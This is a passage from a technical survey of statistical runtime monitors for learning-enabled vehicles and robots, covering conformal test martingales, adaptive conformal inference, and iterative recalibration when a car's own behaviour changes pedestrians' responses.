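With a threshold of 100, the alarm comes at the seventh input. If there is no change, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose every gambler stops on reaching 100. The game is fair, so their average wealth can't exceed 1. If more than 1% of them reached 100, those gamblers alone would bring the average above 1. The limit applies to the whole period of operation, however long, so the monitor can check after every input.

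The emergency-brake detector does not have this guarantee. Its autoencoder version bets on 10 or 20 variations of the same image, and their p-values tend to be small together. Its p-value formula also leaves out the "+1", so a single image stranger than all 2,040 calibration images has a p-value of zero and makes the wealth infinite.

### A fixed calibration set and a late change

When a detector ranks each input among all earlier ones, inputs that arrive after a change join the comparison set, so the new kind of input soon looks normal. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) avoid this by keeping the calibration set fixed.

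But a fixed calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. If its scores happen to be low, every later p-value tends to be too small, and the wealth can grow when nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues therefore apply a correction to each bet that covers the possible error of the calibration set. With a simple version of the correction, set at 95% confidence, the average p-value must differ from 0.5 by more than 0.03 before a bet increases the wealth with 2,040 calibration scores, and by more than 0.12 with 127. At an alarm threshold of 100, the total false-alarm probability is just under 6%, which combines the 5% chance that the calibration error exceeds the correction with the 1% chance of a false alarm when it doesn't. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the correction by calculating exactly how each new rank depends on the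 earlier ones.

A long run of normal inputs also delays detection, because the gambler keeps losing. With the 0.5/√p bet, wealth typically falls to about four billionths after 100 normal inputs. Reaching 100 then takes 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row, compared with three at the start. After 4,000 normal inputs, it takes about 480.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the starting money among many gamblers who begin betting at different times. A gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing beforehand, so the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. They prove that no method with a lifetime limit on false alarms can improve on this in general. In their experiments, when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, the method detected it two to five times faster than earlier martingales.

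### WATCH: changes that weights can correct

An ordinary test martingale raises an alarm at any change it can detect, including one that makes the task easier. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces such alarms with weighted p-values, in which calibration runs count for more if their inputs have become more common.

WATCH runs two martingales. One tracks only the inputs, and the other, the main monitor, tracks prediction errors, such as the gap between the estimated and true distance to the car ahead. When the input monitor detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate the weights. The main monitor then tests whether the weighted calibration data still match the new errors.

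| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | The inputs changed, and the weights correct for it | Continue with weighted bounds |
| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for the weights | Collect data and retrain |
| Quiet | Alarm | The same inputs now lead to different outputs | Retrain |

Prinster and colleagues tested this on tabular data and images, but not on a vehicle. In one test, they brightened some of the images given to a classifier. When the brightening was slight and more than half the images were unaltered, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. When the brightening was strong and only 30% of the images were unaltered, the weighted martingale raised one too.

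Another experiment changed the relation between inputs and outputs in three data sets. The weighted martingale detected the change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, a method that tracks how often prediction intervals miss the true value took 537, 603 and 803. The ordinary martingale was as fast as the weighted one, so the weights prevent unnecessary alarms but do not speed up detection.

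The main monitor needs the true outputs. A car doesn't know the true distance while it is braking, although it may be able to reconstruct it later from other sensors. Any delay in obtaining the true outputs adds directly to the detection delay.

### Telling a bad camera from a new airport

Robots often repeat a task, such as taxiing along a runway, so *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) treats each whole run as one data point. A neural network receives one old and one new example and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it has a 50% chance of being right, however well it was trained. The method keeps a running score, called wealth, that starts at 1. Each correct prediction multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 runs.

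*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs several of these monitors at once to find the cause of a change. For a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera, one monitor tracks the images and another tracks the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline. A degraded camera changes the images first, while a new airport also changes the aircraft's path. The paper repeats the test on a real free-flyer, a robot that glides almost without friction on a granite surface to imitate a spacecraft. The table gives the average number of steps before an alarm.

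| Change | Recency monitor | Ordinary conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, noisy camera | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| Taxiing, new airport | 21.7 | 62.8 |
| Free-flyer, noisy camera | 23.5 | 31.9 |
| Free-flyer, new starting position | 18.2 | 58.3 |

Neither method raised a false alarm in tests where nothing changed. The diagnosis matters because the two problems need different repairs. Camera noise raised the aircraft's mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the camera brought it back to 0.175, but retraining on recent images reduced it only to 0.428. At the new airport, retraining reduced the error from 0.771 to 0.225, while a new camera left it at 0.759.

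### When successive images are alike

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only if the p-values have the assumed joint distribution when nothing has changed. P-values from successive camera images don't meet this condition. Suppose a harmless shadow gives each image a p-value of 0.04, which multiplies the wealth by 2.5. Six such images in a row multiply it by about 244, so a shadow that lasts 0.3 seconds can cause an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos observe that the martingale would keep growing on normal driving images, and therefore use only a short window of recent ones. This stops the growth from continuing indefinitely, but all the images in a window can still show the same shadow.

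WATCH has the same difficulty because its theory assumes that a new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Camera images violate this assumption, since the next image resembles the latest one more than those from a minute ago. An early version of the theory left the assumption out, and Prinster and colleagues later added it.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how badly the guarantee can fail. They monitored forecasting models on five real data streams, including weather and electricity use, with a false-alarm limit of 5%. On artificial exchangeable data, at most one run in 60 raised an alarm. On the real streams without added errors, all 135 runs did, though the limit would allow about seven. Some of these alarms may reflect real changes, since nobody can show that a weather record is free of them. But all 60 runs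 on artificial data with a fixed pattern and no drift also raised alarms, because the forecasting system's adaptation made the scores dependent. The automatic response to these alarms also did harm, at one moment increasing the error on the weather stream twelvefold.

Luo and colleagues avoid dependence between images by using whole runs, but they must wait for at least 13 of them. A monitor that must react within a run can get its threshold from complete runs without a change. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) records the highest value that the martingale reaches in each such run, and sets the threshold by the usual conformal rank. The method is meant to give a lower threshold than Ville's inequality, but it also allows for similar images within a run, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. The limit on false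 alarms applies to each run of a fixed length, so at δ = 0.05 a fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day could have 500 false alarms a day.

Another approach is to test predictions that already take the past into account. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) tests a robot's position filter, which updates its estimate with each measurement. The test checks whether the filter's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, given everything observed so far. Successive outputs can be dependent, but the false-alarm guarantee requires the filter to be correct at every step, not just on average.

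### Unusual inputs and unsafe ones

In one of the normal braking runs, a harmless speed-limit sign made the p-values drop because the autoencoder could not reconstruct it well. The p-values recovered once the car had passed the sign. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a self-driving controller on roads with painted lines designed to mislead it. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. If every alarm had stopped the car, 36 of the stops would have been unnecessary.

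A dangerous input can also look ordinary. If a camera freezes on a typical image with a p-value of 0.5, each repetition multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.71, so the evidence of a change shrinks even though the camera no longer shows the road ahead. Worn brakes may also leave the images unchanged. A child running into the road is an emergency even if the calibration data contain many such scenes. Luo and colleagues say that their monitor is not meant to trigger a safety response to a sudden event within a run. Monitors that predict the outcome of the current run, such as those for the F-16 and the robot arms, serve that purpose.

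A martingale can come closer to measuring danger if it tests performance directly. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, do this for software that follows an object through a video. The user defines a tracking quality M between 0 and 1 and a minimum acceptable level m. At each image, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(m − M)

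where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier images. If the expected quality, given the past, never falls below m, the gambler can't expect to gain, and Ville's inequality applies even though successive images are alike. With m = 0.55 and the largest bet they allow, a quality of 0.15 multiplies the wealth by 1.36 per image. The alarm at 100 then comes after 15 images, or half a second of video at 30 images per second. An unusual scene that the software tracks well does not cause an alarm.

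The best measure of tracking quality compares the software's box around the object with the true box, which is rarely available during operation. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues therefore also use the tracker's own confidence. They note that such measures can stay high after the tracker has drifted. A tracker that follows the wrong car with high confidence would not trigger an alarm. When confidence is the measure, the guarantee limits alarms while confidence is high, not necessarily while tracking is good.

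### What no alarm means

The calibration may no longer hold even if a detector has raised no alarm. Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed changes, so a test that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Luo and colleagues point out that no useful test can guarantee how soon it will detect a change, because a small enough change is almost impossible to distinguish from chance. In the position-filter test in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, the monitor raised an alarm in only nine of 20 runs with the largest drift.

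Such a change can matter, as it did for the F-16 flights with shifted starting conditions, where the uncorrected direct monitor fell short of its target. Given the starting conditions of one old and one new flight, even the best possible classifier would identify the newer one only 58% of the time. With the bet that Luo and colleagues use, the wealth grows in the long run only if the classifier is right more than 62% of the time, so their monitor would probably never detect this shift. Even with the best bet for a 58% success rate, an alarm would take about 370 flights on average, and the invalid bound would remain in use until then.

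## Adjusting the bound during operation: small-scale race cars

Adaptive conformal prediction corrects the bound each time an outcome becomes known, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a success. Unlike a shift detector, it does not test whether conditions have changed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method and proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data.

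*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction to monitor two simulated cars. One is an F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale race car that drives around a square of hallways. The other shares a two-lane race track with other vehicles. At each step, a neural network forecasts the car's next five states. The monitor then uses the direct method from the F-16 study, except that the bound C changes while the car drives.

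Like Cai and Koutsoukos, they found that unusual inputs can be harmless. When they changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass in a cart-pole simulation, many trajectories differed greatly from those in training but still had high robustness values.

### The update rule and its proof

The engineer sets a target δ for the share of misses. The method also keeps a working level δₜ, which changes at every step, and uses the 1−δₜ quantile of the scores collected so far as the bound Cₜ. If eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a success, the update is

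δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where γ is the step size. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which makes the next bound a higher quantile. A success raises the level by 0.0005, so it takes 19 successes to cancel one miss.

If the level falls to zero or below, the bound becomes infinite and the monitor always raises an alarm. If the level reaches 1 or more, the bound becomes minus infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. The proof depends on these two extremes. An infinite bound can't miss, so a level at or below zero can only rise. A bound of minus infinity always misses, so a level at or above 1 can only fall. Each step changes the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1+γ.

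Adding up all T updates gives

δ_{T+1} = δ₁ + γ(Tδ − number of misses)

and therefore

average error − δ = (δ₁ − δ_{T+1}) / (γT)

The last level δ_{T+1} is at least −γ, so the average error exceeds δ by at most (δ₁+γ)/(γT). It is also at most 1+γ, so the average error falls below δ by at most (1−δ₁+γ)/(γT). Gibbs and Candès combine the two limits:

|average error − δ| ≤ (max(δ₁, 1−δ₁) + γ) / (γT)

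This argument involves no probability. It holds for dependent time steps and for shifts of any size, even if an adversary picks the data.

With δ = δ₁ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.96/10 = 0.096, so the theorem allows misses on up to 14.6% of steps, almost three times the target. However, the 0.096 is only needed to limit how far the miss rate can fall below the target. The same proof shows that the rate can exceed the target by at most 0.06/10 = 0.006, so at most 5.6% of steps can be misses. Lin and colleagues state the guarantee in this tighter, one-sided form.

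Even the one-sided limit is loose for short runs. An F1Tenth run lasts at most 200 steps, and at that length, the paper's settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 give a limit that allows a miss rate of up to 20.5%.

A larger γ tightens the limit but can make the monitor useless. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit after 1,000 steps is 5.1%, but a single miss at the starting level makes the bound infinite for the next 19 steps, and the monitor raises an alarm at each one.

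### Results for the two cars

The F1Tenth car must stay more than 0.3 m from the walls, and the car on the race track must stay more than 5.4 m from other vehicles. To create a shift, Lin and colleagues removed up to five of the F1Tenth car's 21 LiDAR readings or added noise to them. On the race track, they trained with one other vehicle and tested with up to five. The monitor always received the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, so the shift affected it only by changing how the cars drove.

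Recall is the share of violations that the monitor warned about, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. Each cell gives recall, then precision, averaged over ten trials.

| Bound on the forecast | F1Tenth, familiar | F1Tenth, 5 readings missing | F1Tenth, strongest noise | Race track, 5 other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.93 | 0.48, 1.00 | 0.79, 0.97 | 0.82, 0.71 |
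| Fixed | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.67 |
| Robust, for a limited shift | 0.50, 0.72 | 0.45, 0.87 | 0.63, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.71 |
| Adaptive | 0.90, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.61 | 0.97, 0.54 |
| Adaptive, with retraining | – | 0.94, 0.76 | 0.98, 0.79 | 0.98, 0.59 |

The adaptive bound usually detects more violations than the fixed one but raises more false alarms. With five other vehicles, almost half of its alarms are false. Timeliness, the number of steps between the alarm and the violation, is at most five. In the three shifted settings, it averaged 2.9 to 4.2 steps without a bound and 4.8 to 4.9 with the adaptive bound and retraining.

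The target coverage was 90%. For the F1Tenth car, the fixed bound covered 92% of steps in familiar conditions, 88% with five readings missing, 72% with the strongest noise and 64% with five other vehicles on the track. Lin and colleagues show the adaptive bound's coverage only as curves, which stay within the theorem's limits, though those limits are wide at first.

The results for the robust bound are hard to trust. It uses a higher-ranked score than the fixed bound, from the same calibration scores, so it should cover at least as many steps. Yet its reported coverage for the F1Tenth car in familiar conditions is 41%, compared with 92% for the fixed bound.

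### Retraining the predictor

A large bound compensates for bad forecasts at the cost of false alarms. Lin and colleagues therefore also improve the forecasts through incremental learning, which trains a model on new data while preserving what it learned before:

1. When the error in a forecast's robustness value exceeds a threshold, save the states before and after the forecast.
2. Sort the saved trajectories into clusters of similar ones.
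3. Train an additional predictor for each new cluster.
4. During operation, use the predictor whose cluster best matches the car's recent states.

Keeping several predictors matters because retraining can make a predictor less accurate in situations it used to handle well. On the F1Tenth course, the original network made poor forecasts at the corners. The retrained network did better there but worse on the straights.

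With five other vehicles, retraining cut the average forecast error from 0.634 to 0.268, below the 0.332 in familiar conditions. It also raised the fixed bound's coverage from 64% to 83%. With the strongest LiDAR noise, coverage rose from 72% to 87%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from better forecasts rather than from adapting the bound.

The researchers retrained the predictors separately for each kind of shift, so the last row of the table describes a car that has already encountered the new conditions. When a car encounters them for the first time, only the adaptive bound helps.

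### An average can hide the dangerous moment

With five LiDAR readings missing, the fixed bound's coverage was 88%, close to the target, but the monitor missed 44% of violations, a recall of 0.56. Recall was the same with the adaptive bound. When average coverage is close to the target, the update rule has little to correct, even if the bound fails just before collisions.

After a long run without misses, the rule can also allow many misses in a row. Suppose a car with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01 drives down a long straight where the forecasts keep improving, and the bound holds for 400 steps, which raises the level from 0.05 to 0.25. At the next corner, the bound can then fail 27 times in a row before the level drops below zero. The average error over all 427 steps is 6.3%, which is within the theorem's limit of 6.4%.

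A useless rule can also satisfy the guarantee. A monitor that uses an infinite bound for 19 of every 20 steps and a bound of minus infinity for the other has exactly 95% coverage in the long run, without using any observations. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* that a further guarantee can exclude such rules by limiting regret, the difference between a method's total loss and that of the best fixed setting in hindsight.

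Defenders of adaptive bounds reply that without them there may be no guarantee at all. The robust correction for a shift of known size works only if the shift is smaller than δ, which is 0.1 for 90% coverage. Lin and colleagues estimated total variation distances of 0.14 to 0.45 for their cars, so no such correction could give 90% coverage. The estimated distance was above 0.1 even under familiar conditions, though this may partly be estimation error, since the F1Tenth car had only about 61 calibration runs.

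If the shift has no known limit, a fixed bound could fail at every step after it. An adaptive bound that starts at δ₁ = 0.05 with γ = 0.01 can fail at most six times in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. However, the adaptive guarantee is weaker than the robust one, and Lin and colleagues understate the difference when they call the robust guarantee "slightly stronger". The robust guarantee limits the probability of failure at a given check, while the adaptive one limits only its average over many checks.

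Strict control of the average error also makes the bound less accurate at individual steps when nothing has changed. Over 10,000 independent steps, a perfectly calibrated bound with δ = 0.1 misses about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 30. A rule that keeps the count much closer to 1,000 has to make its bounds too small after a stretch with few misses and too large after a stretch with many. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that this loss of accuracy begins when the permitted gap between average error and target shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. If the gap shrinks no faster than that, a method can stay within it on every data sequence and still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are independent.

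With a constant γ, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, which puts the rule at a disadvantage. Gui and colleagues instead use the ordinary split conformal bound and override it only when the number of misses is about to exceed the limit.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The update rule depends on whether the last bound held, which for a five-step forecast can only be checked five steps later. Lin and colleagues then compare the completed forecast's score with the current bound, but the monitor used an older bound to decide whether to raise an alarm for that forecast. The theorem therefore limits how often the scores of old forecasts exceed the current bound, and does not directly limit how often they exceed the bounds used for the alarms.

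A simple solution is to run five copies of the rule in turn. The first handles steps 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second handles steps 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each keeps its own level. The outcome of a copy's last prediction is available before it makes the next one, so the original proof applies to each copy. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that the delayed rule is equivalent to such a set of interleaved sequences. Each copy makes a fifth of the updates, so the permitted excess is five times as large. In the example with 1,000 steps, the limit rises from 5.6% to 8%.

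How much a delay matters depends on how long errors stay similar. A half-second delay does little harm if a gust lasts ten seconds, but makes the feedback almost useless if the gust lasts a quarter of a second. El Halabi and Brandt express this as the ratio of the delay to the time over which the dependence between errors fades. In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when the forecast errors faded gradually, but less well when large errors came in bursts or the system switched between regimes.

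Some outcomes are never observed. For example, if a backup controller takes over after an alarm, nobody learns whether the original run would have violated the specification. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) considers a system that receives an outcome only if it requests one, and also uses interleaved copies to handle delays. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers a system that can track only some of its pending predictions and must choose which ones to track and for how long.

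The feedback can also be wrong. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies this problem. The rule controls only the misses that the system records. If a faulty sensor reports half of all misses as successes, a recorded miss rate of 5% means a true miss rate of 10%.

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) studies a simulated quadcopter whose neural network learns the effect of wind during flight. Checking the network's error at a given instant would require the true acceleration, which the quadcopter does not measure. The method instead compares the actual change in position and speed over the past half second with the change that the model predicts. Ten interleaved thresholds cover the ten steps of the planning horizon. To turn the accumulated error into a limit on the disturbance at each instant,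 the paper assumes that the disturbance changes no faster than a known rate. The original theorem needed no such assumption about the data.

The quadcopter had to fly through a narrow gap between obstacles, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Source of the bound | Network learns in flight | Disturbance within the bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | Yes | 98.77% | Passed through the gap |
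| Adaptive conformal | No | 94.0% | Safety margin too wide for the gap |
| Disturbance observer | Yes | 50% | Hit an obstacle |

As with the race cars, good forecasts mattered as much as the adaptive bound, because without learning, the bound was valid but too large for the task. The flight lasted five seconds at 20 updates per second, so each of the ten thresholds had only about nine updates. The long-run theorem guarantees very little over so few updates, and the high coverage probably comes from conservative steps elsewhere in the method.

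### Misses with different costs

The standard rule treats every miss alike, whether the car brushes the edge of its safety margin or hits a wall. Wu and colleagues replace the error eₜ with a loss

Lₜ = eₜ(1 + βcₜ)

where cₜ is the cost of the violation, from 0 to 1, and β sets how much cost matters. With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and β = 4, a harmless miss lowers the level by 0.009 and the worst violation lowers it by 0.049. The average loss converges to δ by the same proof as before. It follows that violations occur in at most a δ share of steps in the long run, and that their average cost per step is at most δ/β. This requires a control action that satisfies the current safety margin to exist at every step, which in practice means having a backup such as an emergency brake.

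Wu and colleagues tested the rule on four control problems for 10,000 steps each. In one, after the dynamics changed, the cost-aware controller recovered after a single violation, while the standard one committed ten. On Mountain Car, they compared several values of δ:

| Rule | δ | Steps with a violation | Average cost per step | Task cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
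| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

At the same δ, the cost-aware rule is much safer than the standard rule. But the standard rule with δ = 0.01 does better than the cost-aware rule with δ = 0.1 on all three measures. On this problem, an engineer could have gotten the same benefit from the standard rule by choosing a stricter target.

### Learned safety filters and world models

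A safety filter switches to a safer policy, as in the Simplex architecture, when a proposed action looks too dangerous. In robots that rely on cameras, the safety value used to make this decision often comes from a neural network. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, which adapts the switching threshold. Its score is the amount by which the safety value predicted for an action exceeds the value computed after the next observation.

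In a simulated driving task of 1,000 steps, a car must reach goals without hitting obstacles:

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, δ = 0.2 | 36 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, δ = 0.1 | 20 | 0.80 |

ACoFi is clearly better than the fixed threshold, though both filters keep the car from reaching most of the goals. "Unsafe" means the learned safety value was too low. The guarantee and these counts both depend on the network correctly identifying danger, because neither is directly about collisions.

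*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how this can fail. Many learned filters rely on a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop using a compressed representation called a latent state. In the paper's simulation, a car enters a slippery zone that makes it 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's score stays at zero for several steps, and the car hits an obstacle. Both safety values in the score come from networks trained on the same wrong model, so they can agree even when both are wrong. The score then misses the error, and an adaptive bound can correct only errors that its score measures.

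Cao and Bansal's score is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new camera image. This distance rises sharply in the slippery zone. Their filter then acts on the lowest safety value among all latent states within the adaptive bound, which steers the car away in time.

They also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded movements that had succeeded or failed. When the world model received camera images ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. Their filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step instead of 17 to 18, which is still fast enough for the arm's 15 steps per second.

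An infinite bound would be useless here because it would include latent states that correspond to no possible scene, so Cao and Bansal cap the bound at a value calibrated on 30 complete runs. With the cap, the bound can fail even when the working level is zero, so the original proof no longer applies. Their theorem requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees with probability at least 75% that the bound fails on at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. If the 30 calibration runs were ordinary, the theorem doesn't cover the runs with delayed images, where the filter had its clearest advantage.

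## When the system's own behaviour causes the shift: a car and a pedestrian

An adaptive bound adjusts to a shift only after it has happened. Engineers can prepare for one kind of shift because their own updates cause it. Suppose a self-driving car shares a crossing with pedestrians. An engineer records how people walk, calibrates a bound on the error in forecasting their positions, and programs the car to stay at least that much further from each forecast position. The car now slows down earlier. Some pedestrians who used to wait now step out in front of it, so the recordings no longer describe how people behave around this car. Recalibrating on new recordings changes the bound and therefore the driving, which may change pedestrians' behaviour again.

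Geng and colleagues avoided a similar circular dependency by fixing the controller before calibration, which is impossible here because the bound is part of the controller. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) instead update the bound in rounds and allow in advance for the reaction each update could cause (*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*).

### The old bound plus M

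The method uses one fixed forecast of the pedestrian's path. A run's score is the largest distance between the pedestrian and the forecast position at any time step. The car plans a route that always stays at least the required minimum distance plus a radius r away from the forecast position.

Suppose the same pedestrian, with the same intentions and random influences, meets the car under the old driving policy and under a new one, and the change of policy can raise the score by at most M. If the score was at most C under the old policy, it is at most C + M under the new one. So if C covers 90% of runs under the old policy, we know before the car has driven under the new policy that C + M will cover at least 90% of runs.

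This argument comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and others developed in 2022 for inputs that an attacker can alter by a limited amount. Here the pedestrian's reaction replaces the attack. Like the correction for small differences between a simulator and a real machine, this one adds a distance to the bound. It therefore works for any finite M, although a large M may leave the car without a route.

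The guarantee is calibration-conditional, and the target in the experiments is at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to each update separately. By the union bound, an engineer can get 95% confidence in 20 updates together by requiring 99.75% confidence in each.

### Computing M from a sensitivity analysis

To find M, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues track how far two runs can drift apart. A change in the car's control inputs moves the car, and the car's new position moves the pedestrian. If dₜ is the distance between the pedestrian's positions in the two runs at step t, then

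dₜ₊₁ ≤ a·dₜ + b·(largest change in the control input)

The constants a and b come from Lipschitz constants for the car's motion and the pedestrian's reaction. Applying this inequality from the first step to the last gives M.

M depends on the new policy, which depends on the new radius, which depends on M. One way out is a numerical search that runs the planner for each candidate radius. A faster way assumes that the planner is Lipschitz too, so that a small change in the radius changes the control inputs only slightly. A single number κ then links the two ends: changing the radius from r to r′ raises any score by at most κ|r′ − r|. The new radius must satisfy

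r′ ≥ C + κ|r′ − r|

If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

- r′ = (C + κr)/(1 + κ) if C is at most r, so the radius shrinks or stays the same
- r′ = (C − κr)/(1 − κ) if C is above r, so the radius grows

### Two updates

Suppose the car starts with a cautious radius of 2 m, and κ = 0.25. Recordings under this policy give C = 1 m. The new radius is (1 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 1.2 m. As a check, the radius has shrunk by 0.8 m, so scores can rise by at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 m, and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 m, which matches the new radius.

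The car now passes closer, and pedestrians swerve more. New recordings give C = 1.1 m, so the next radius is (1.1 + 0.25 × 1.2)/1.25 = 1.12 m.

The table compares this with recalibration that leaves out M. It assumes that the radius needed for 90% coverage rises by 12.5 cm for every metre the car's radius shrinks, and it ignores sampling error.

| Round | Radius with M | Radius needed | Radius without M | Radius needed |
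|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 m | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 1.00 m |
| After one update | 1.20 m | 1.10 m | 1.00 m | 1.125 m |
| After two updates | 1.12 m | 1.11 m | 1.125 m | 1.11 m |

With both methods, the radius approaches 1.11 m, where recalibrating no longer changes it. But without M, the radius after one update is too small, so the car drives a whole round with an invalid bound.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove convergence for κ below 1/3 by showing that each update multiplies the distance to the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), plus a term for sampling error. That factor covers updates that enlarge the radius. For updates that shrink it, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 whenever κ is below 1. A valid correction leaves the radius at or above the next calibrated bound, apart from sampling error, so after a cautious start nearly every update should shrink the radius.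 The limit of 1/3 is therefore probably stricter than necessary.

### The car and the quadcopter

In the car simulation, a formula moves the pedestrian away from the car, and does so faster when the car is close. The forecast deliberately leaves out this reaction. Each round has 1,000 runs of 50 steps. With M included, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, and coverage met the 90% target in every round. Without M, recalibration gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the radius had settled. Two methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to near zero.

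These failures mean that the pedestrian left the predicted region, not that the car hit anyone. Many of them were probably harmless, because the simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car.

The sensitivity bound is far too loose for this simulation. At distances of 0.8 or more, the pedestrian formula gives a ≈ 1.076 and b ≈ 0.38. With these values, the bound allows a change of 0.1 in the car's speed to move the pedestrian by about 19 units after 50 steps. But the pedestrian moves away from the car at a speed of at most 1, so it can move at most 5 units in the five-second run. Shifting the car's route by one unit within five seconds takes a speed change of at least 0.2, so κ would be at least 38 instead of below 1.

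Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. They suggest instead using the steepest change observed between runs at different radii as an estimate. They do not report κ for the car, but the explicit update must have used a much smaller value than the formula gives.

In the other experiment, a quadcopter flew among five others in a simulator, with κ set to 0.6. The radius started at 8 m, fell to 3.82 m after one update and was about 1.02 m after five. The reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%. Calibrating once gave a radius of 1.31 m, so repeated calibration let the quadcopter fly closer to the others.

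All four methods avoided every collision, including the one that recalibrated without M. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in a group where every quadcopter did the same, so they hardly reacted to the change of policy. The experiment shows that the method can reduce excess caution, but it doesn't test the protection that M provides.

### A bound that reproduces itself

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) looks for a bound that stays correct under the behaviour it causes, like the 1.11 m in the example. It draws on performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. The method calibrates, deploys the new controller, records new runs and calibrates again until the bound stops changing. To avoid large jumps, each new bound is a weighted average of the previous bound and the recalibrated one.

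Their convergence theorem uses two sensitivities. One limits how much the bound can change when the distribution of runs changes, and the other limits how much the distribution can change when the bound does. If their product is below 1, the process is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. For example, if the product is 0.5, a bound that starts 40 cm from the fixed point is at most 20 cm away after one round and 10 cm after two, ignoring sampling error and the averaging.

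The theorem gives no guarantee for any round before convergence. In the table above, recalibration without M converges quickly but still fails after one update. Binny and Dixit also start with no safety margin, and 42.5% of their initial runs with two vehicles ended in a collision, a rate that is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used conformal bounds, with an allowed miss rate of 15%. Calibrating once on 1,000 runs gave a miss rate of 0.3%, but the regions were so large that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and 90.5% of runs succeeded. Calibrating in four rounds of 250 runs each raised the success rate to 96.5%, or to 97% if the forecaster was retrained in every round.

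With three vehicles that all use conformal bounds, the error was in the opposite direction. Calibrating once gave a miss rate of 40.4%, about four times the allowed 10%. The table shows how misses and collisions changed over the rounds.

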